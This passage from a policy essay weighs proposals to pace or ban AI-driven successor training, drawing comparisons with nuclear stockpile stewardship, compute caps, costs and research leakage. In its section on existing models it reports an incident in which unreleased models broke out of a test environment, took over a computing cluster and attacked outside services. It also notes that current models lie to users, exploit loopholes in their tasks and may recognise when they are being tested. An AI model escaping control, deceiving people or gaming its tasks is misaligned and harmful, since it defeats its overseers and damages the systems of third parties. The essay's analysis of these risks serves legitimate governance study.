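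If the cap covered all research instead, safety would compete with capabilities for the same 20,000 chips and might well lose. The narrower cap is better for safety researchers, but it gives companies a reason to relabel capability work as safety work. Inspectors would face the same problem as with Anthropic's wait, but all year round. A combined limit could reserve a share of chips for safety, although somebody would still have to check how those chips were used.

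Lifland prefers caps to Amodei's plan to block models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety. Officials enforcing that plan would have to judge how dangerous each model was, which is harder than counting chips, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes. The first practical step would be to find out how companies use their computers now, and Jurkovic lists measuring this among the technical foundations for a pause.

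A fixed compute cap would become less effective over time, for the same reason a fixed limit on training would. If better AI researchers choose their experiments more carefully, they will learn more from the same 20,000 chips. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, or combine it with a waiting period that kept the newest models out of the research.

### Is a wait too weak?

Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's trial is close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, and six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop.

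His figure of 84 days is deliberately generous to Anthropic, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, as in the example above, six waits would delay Anthropic by only 28 days.

Häggström also objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. But a long wait at Anthropic alone would mainly delay Anthropic. Its rivals are only a few months behind, so one of them could take the lead and reach the same capabilities at about the time Anthropic would have. This is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of, say, 30.

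Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it can be built safely. According to Parekh, he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that, so the United States could probably keep its lead if it alone adopted the 60-day rule, but not if it adopted a much longer one.

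The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as the country could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

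The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. If another year or two is enough, a domestic speed limit stricter than the present proposal could provide that time. If alignment needs ten years, almost any rule that leaves China out will fail, and the length of the waiting period hardly matters.

### Is it self-serving or harmful?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic already waits voluntarily, so it would gain something from a law that made its competitors wait too. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the plan to hurt the company much.

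Mathias Biilmann of the software company Netlify rejected this kind of explanation in September, before the plan appeared. In *Natural pacing through human accountability* (Biilmann, 2026), he called it disingenuous to treat AI leaders' warnings as a scheme for regulatory capture when the simpler explanation is that they are afraid. But fear doesn't rule out self-interest, just as the weapons laboratories' directors could worry about both the stockpile and their budgets.

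The plan's contents are better evidence than anyone's motives. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden a small newcomer. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the final law set up licences or tests that only today's leaders could afford.

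Within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, did not. Parekh reports that Washington then called it a hoax. But it is easy to support a slowdown in general, and Leicht (2026) pointed out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had yet settled what "pacing" would mean, so opponents attacked things that supporters didn't want and supporters promised benefits that might never appear.

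Other critics think a slowdown would do lasting damage. In another LessWrong post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little money and slow progress, and the world might never get the benefits of superintelligence. This is a serious objection to the pause Lifland wants, but a much weaker one to a waiting period, because companies could keep selling their models and investors would only have to accept slower improvement.

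Biilmann would rely on accountability instead of a speed limit. He argues that companies and their staff would slow down when they needed to if they had to answer for what their systems did. He also expects smaller accidents to come before any catastrophe. Amodei wants liability too, but doesn't think it is enough to ensure safety. Courts usually act after the damage is done, which works for repeated accidents of moderate size but much less well if the first serious failure is irreversible. That possibility is the main reason for wanting a speed limit.

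## What research a ban on AI-driven successor training would have to permit, and its price

After 1992 American weapons scientists could no longer explode a warhead to see whether it worked, and stewardship gave them other ways to judge it. Under a ban on AI-driven successor training, engineers could still run every model already in use, as often as they liked, and see how it behaved. They would lose only the option of having AI build the next one, so the ban would be closer to a ban on new warhead designs than to a ban on nuclear tests.

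The main technical argument for stewardship therefore doesn't apply to AI. Other reasons to permit research do, and their strength depends on how much the ban covers. Under a narrow ban, people could keep training new models as long as AI systems didn't do the work. Alignment researchers would still have new models to study and would mainly lose fast help from AI systems. Under a wide ban such as the MIRI draft, they would also lose most new models, whoever built them.

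### What would still need doing

| Need | How the nuclear programme met it | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in what already exists | Inspection, simulation and a yearly assessment | Engineers can test the model itself |
| Making the banned thing safe | No real equivalent | Alignment research, a main reason for having a ban |
| Catching cheats | Seismic stations and intelligence | Chip monitoring, code checks and interviews |
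| Deciding whether to end the ban | Yearly advice on whether the weapons needed a test | Evidence that stronger systems would be safe |

Confidence in existing models is the easiest of these to provide. A model is a fixed set of numbers, so it doesn't corrode in storage, but people keep finding new things to do with it. Scher and colleagues want the coalition's staff to keep watching old models partly because someone might discover a way of prompting one that greatly improves its score on a critical test. Companies have commercial reasons to do much of this work, so a ban mostly has to avoid obstructing it. The draft's limit on further training of older models might unintentionally stop a developer from retraining one to remove a serious fault.

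Work on catching cheats is also fairly safe to permit, because better chip monitoring doesn't make models more capable. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends test sites for monitoring hardware, prize competitions and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

Alignment research and gathering the evidence for lifting a ban are much harder, and largely the same work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, proposes ending a worldwide halt only when there is "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophe. The team thinks this might take decades of dedicated research. Yet the paper also says that the question of what to do during a long moratorium "can mostly be pushed to the future".

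The nuclear case is a reason to doubt that advice. Reis's team planned the substitute for testing three years before the treaty, and the main tools still took more than a decade to build, while the people who could judge the results grew old. Researchers would also have much less bargaining power if they had to wait until after a ban for money, computers and access to models.

### Who could block a ban, and what would compensate them

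The laboratory directors mattered in 1995 because the Senate trusted their word on the weapons. AI companies similarly know more than the government about their own work. The Institute for Progress finds that much of the crucial information about automated AI research stays inside the companies, and that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with it. Officials considering a ban would therefore have to ask the companies how close the danger was.

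An American law would need only ordinary votes in Congress and the president's signature. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and probably China's agreement. Companies have no formal veto over either, but they can lobby and dispute any technical claim that outsiders cannot check.

Employees of frontier AI companies may be easier to win over than the owners. More than 1,300 of them signed the July 2026 letter asking the government to support tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a ban, but many would presumably be willing to take paid safety work instead.

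Research funding would not compensate AI companies' shareholders for a training ban the way it compensated the weapons laboratories for the test ban. The laboratories depended on government money, so a bigger research budget directly replaced what they were losing. AI companies depend on customers and investors, and a grant for alignment research would not replace the sales a company expected from its next model.

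The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a more promising proposal. The government would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. If a company has 100,000 chips that each earn $5 an hour, the 70% share would bring in about $3.1 billion a year, and the company would no longer have to pay for an expensive race to train the next model.

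This protects present income but not the growth that many investors have paid for. If models stopped improving, companies with similar models would also have to compete more on price. A company would most want a rule that also binds its rivals, so that it wouldn't lose customers to a better model. Research money can probably win the consent of researchers, but to win the owners' consent, a government will have to offer them customers, contracts or equal treatment.

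### Small-scale training

The cheapest way to permit substitute research is to let people train small models. The MIRI draft allows training runs of up to 10^24 operations, though the larger of these need approval. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would therefore use a fifth to a quarter of the operations that went into these two models, which people found useful in 2025.

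Many ideas that improve small models fail on large ones, as Scher reported, and there is no obvious reason to expect safety methods to carry over more reliably.

The failures also do more harm to safety research than to capabilities research. Suppose one in ten promising ideas survives at large scale. A company can try all ten on a big model and keep the one that works. A safety researcher under a ban can't run that check, and has to decide whether to trust a method on systems nobody is allowed to build.

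The other weakness of small experiments is that they are good at producing ideas that make AI more capable. Many of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 needed only a few chips. Because small experiments are also poor at proving that a powerful system is safe, they do the opposite of what a ban needs.

Having no models to study would be worse. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that early alignment work based on theory did very little at best, and may have spread misleading ideas. One example is "assistance games", a research programme begun by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2016, which the essay describes as mostly irrelevant to modern systems. The essay uses this record to argue against a pause, but the record better supports letting researchers keep training small models, since a small language model resembles a large one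 much more closely than a theory from 2016 does.

### Studying the models that already exist

A ban would leave the strongest existing models in place, and some problems show up only in them. The Institute for Progress describes how, in July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A model trained within the draft's limits in 2025 would presumably have been too weak to do this, so researchers studying such behaviour need access to models that can produce it.

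A method's failure on these models is more informative than its success. Scher and colleagues point out that today's models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. A method that cannot stop this now is unlikely to work on a more capable model, but one that can might still fail later, for instance if a stronger model is better at recognising when it is being tested.

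This channel probably leaks less than small-scale training, because it doesn't require researchers to invent new training methods. It still leaks something, since a better way of prompting an old model makes it more useful for every purpose, and working out why a model reasons badly gives researchers a clue about how to train a better one.

The practical difficulty is access. Anyone can study a model whose weights are public, but the companies keep the weights of their best models private, and under the draft no country would gain access to a model it had not trained unless the owner agreed. A ban that relied on this channel would need to include a right of access. The Institute for Progress proposes that the government contract directly with the companies and subsidize the computing power their alignment teams use. This would be useful, but each company would still be in charge of studying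 its own product.

### Letting AI do research under supervision

Could a ban on AI-driven successor training let AI systems do alignment research? They are already good at some of it. In an Anthropic experiment that the Institute for Progress describes, Claude models and two human researchers each spent five to seven days on the same open problem in AI safety, proposing and testing hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%.

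This is the best available evidence that a ban without an exemption would slow alignment research. But it compares the models with only two people, on a problem where progress could be scored. The Institute for Progress warns elsewhere in the report that gains on problems with checkable answers may not transfer to messier ones. Predicting whether an alignment method will still work on a much stronger system is one of those messier problems, because nobody can check the answer in advance.

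The exemption for alignment research would also permit most of what the ban forbids. Improving alignment and building a successor both require an AI system to choose experiments, write training code and interpret results. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the purpose of each project.

The AI Futures Project has discussed a rule that would keep models less than nine months old out of AI research. This rule would be easier to check. The group would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

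A licence for each experiment might work better than a general exemption. The operator would set the question and the computing budget beforehand, run the work on isolated computers, and have people check the results before anyone used them. The licence would forbid the AI system to retrain itself or prepare a successor. This would be slow and would give up part of the advantage of using AI. The July incident also suggests that a computer its owners believe to be isolated may not stay isolated.

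### A public or international laboratory

None of the channels described so far can show how an alignment method works on a system stronger than today's, because that requires building such a system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of letting a single secure and closely monitored project continue during a worldwide moratorium, and lists the conditions for doing so safely as an open research question.

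*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) cites a proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an international body to oversee a moratorium on AI above a certain amount of computing. It would share the benefits of safe systems until experts and policymakers were confident that stronger ones could be developed safely.

A laboratory of this kind could train a slightly stronger model, check whether earlier safety findings still held, and stop if they didn't. Nobody has built such a laboratory, so there is no evidence from 2025 or 2026 on how well this would work. This channel is also the most dangerous, because an experiment that exposes a false safety finding might itself cause the accident the ban was supposed to prevent.

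The nuclear precedents are not encouraging either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the wartime bomb project, and he expects that the key ideas of an AI project would leak even if it were as well guarded as Los Alamos. Others discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China's government would probably suspect the same of a joint AI laboratory in California with mostly American staff.

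The staff of such a laboratory would also know more than anyone about whether the exception was still worth the risk, but they would lose their jobs if the exception ended. Congress had the same problem with Livermore and its laser.

### What the research would cost

A single run at the draft's limit is surprisingly cheap. The number of chip-hours is the number of operations divided by what one chip does in an hour:

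chip-hours = operations / (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Nvidia's B200, the chip that Scher and colleagues used for their cost estimates, performs about 4.5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If it is busy half the time,

10^24 / (4.5 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3,600) ≈ 123,000 chip-hours

Rental prices vary with the contract and the date. At $3 an hour the run would cost about $370,000, at $5 about $620,000, and at $10 about $1.2 million. Buying chips costs about as much, since the 16 H100s that could do the same run in two years would lose much of their $500,000 value in that time.

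A research programme needs many runs, as well as staff, inspectors and access to large models. The estimates below assume $5 per chip-hour and about $460,000 a year per staff member. The staff figure comes from the Institute for Progress's proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, under which 184 people would cost $84 million a year.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
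|---|---|---|
| Small-scale training | 200 runs of 10^24 operations | $120 million |
| Study of existing frontier models | 5,000 chips running all year | $220 million |
| Researchers | 1,000 people | $460 million |
| Inspection | 20 sites with an American and a Chinese inspector always on duty | $90 million |
| Total | | About $890 million |

The inspection line assumes that covering one post around the clock takes five people, so 20 sites need 200 inspectors. All the quantities in the table are illustrative, and the one for frontier models matters most. The 5,000 chips are 5% of the stock of a company with 100,000, and 5% is the share the AI Futures Project would initially devote to safety research. If three companies of that size each gave the full 25%, this item would rise to $3.3 billion and the total to about $4 billion. If each company had a million chips, 25% would cost about $33 billion.

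A laboratory that trained stronger models would cost even more. By the same arithmetic, a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, would cost about $62 million, and a run of 10^27 would cost about $620 million. These figures exclude failed runs and preparatory experiments.

The smaller programme would therefore cost less than stewardship research, at $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year in today's prices, and the larger versions would cost more. The similarity in cost is mostly a coincidence produced by the assumptions. Still, it suggests that a government used to paying for the nuclear programme could afford a serious AI programme, as long as it didn't try to match the companies' computing power.

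Current public proposals are much smaller. The $84 million for CAISI would pay for less than a tenth of the smaller programme. CAISI evaluates models and advises officials, and alignment research is only one of the things it might support. The Institute for Progress calls the sum a minimum. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has recommended $50 million to $100 million.

Company spending on alignment is harder to compare. Companies rarely have to disclose how they divide their computing power between research, training and customers, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a 5% requirement would change anything. Finding out would cost a government almost nothing, and it should do so before setting a figure.

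This research also needs funding. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first fund the coalition's regular budget, with no share reserved for alignment. Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their chips for safety research puts the cost on them instead, because those chips aren't earning money from customers.

### The price of leakage

Money is probably the smaller part of the price. If permitted research keeps making training more efficient, it gradually destroys the limits on which a wide ban depends. At the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that the draft's authors cite, the time until a run of 10^24 operations needs only 10^22 is

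ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

The run that costs $620,000 today would then cost about $6,200. The draft's allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to shrink to about a sixth of one chip to give the same protection.

A ban would presumably stop some of this progress. If permitted research preserves a fraction f of the trend, the time becomes 4.2 / f years:

| Share of the trend that continues | Yearly fall in computing needs | Years until 10^24 becomes 10^22 |
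|---|---|---|
| All | 3 times | 4.2 |
| Half | 1.7 times | 8.4 |
| A fifth | 1.25 times | 21 |
| A tenth | 1.12 times | 42 |

If alignment takes decades, a programme that lets capabilities advance at even half the trend rate would undermine the ban long before the work was finished. A tenth of that rate might be acceptable. Nobody knows which of these a real programme would resemble. In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of a company's computing to safety helps capabilities as much as spending an extra 5% on them directly. That would double the 5% the company was openly allowed to spend on capabilities. But the group did not measure this effect, and progress isn't simply proportional to computing power, so the figure can't be used directly in the table.

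Measuring this leakage would be a good use of the first few million dollars. Researchers could apply each of a sample of published safety methods to an ordinary training run and see how much computing it saved.

The AI Futures Project and MIRI also take nearly opposite positions on publication. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of their required safety research, and most of the code. A company that secretly used this allowance for capability work would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, which is far easier than deciding whether it was about safety. MIRI would restrict the publication of methods that could greatly reduce the computing needed for superintelligence.

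Each side is right about one kind of rule. If inspectors control how companies divide their computing, openness discourages cheating and a rival gains little from the published information. If the rule is a fixed limit on training, a published shortcut helps anyone with 16 hidden chips. A treaty with both kinds of rule could let each country's auditors see everything but delay general publication of anything that saved a lot of computing. The delay would make it harder for independent researchers to check the work, a real loss in a field with so few settled results.

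Safety research can also backfire by speeding up deployment. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. A ban weakens this effect while it lasts, but alignment results that look good on small models would give governments a reason to lift the ban early.

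### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz lists the main objections to nuclear analogies for AI: AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, it is hard to detect, people disagree about the risks, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when the cases differ, because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

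Most critics see enforcement as the greatest difference. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, accepts arms control as a model for setting limits and opening crisis channels, but argues that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong.

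This is true of models and ideas, but less true of large computers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with some preparation, the cost and secrecy problems of inspecting big data centres would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. The nuclear comparison therefore works fairly well for frontier training but poorly for an experiment on eight chips. Leakage from permitted research moves more of the dangerous work from large computers to small ones.

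Nobody seems to have published a comparison between stockpile stewardship and the research that an AI ban would permit. The works in Hatz's review fall into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Paying laboratories to accept a ban is not one of them. The parallel with stewardship is therefore an inference from the two cases.

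Success in stockpile stewardship lets the test ban continue, because the laboratories can report each year that the weapons are still sound, whereas success in alignment research would make the ban on successor training unnecessary. A weapons director who announced failure would have been asking for a return to testing, at the risk of discrediting his own programme. An AI company that announced success would be asking for permission to train and sell its next model, so it would have a strong reason to declare the problem solved too early. A government that paid companies for the research would therefore be unwise to let them judge the results.
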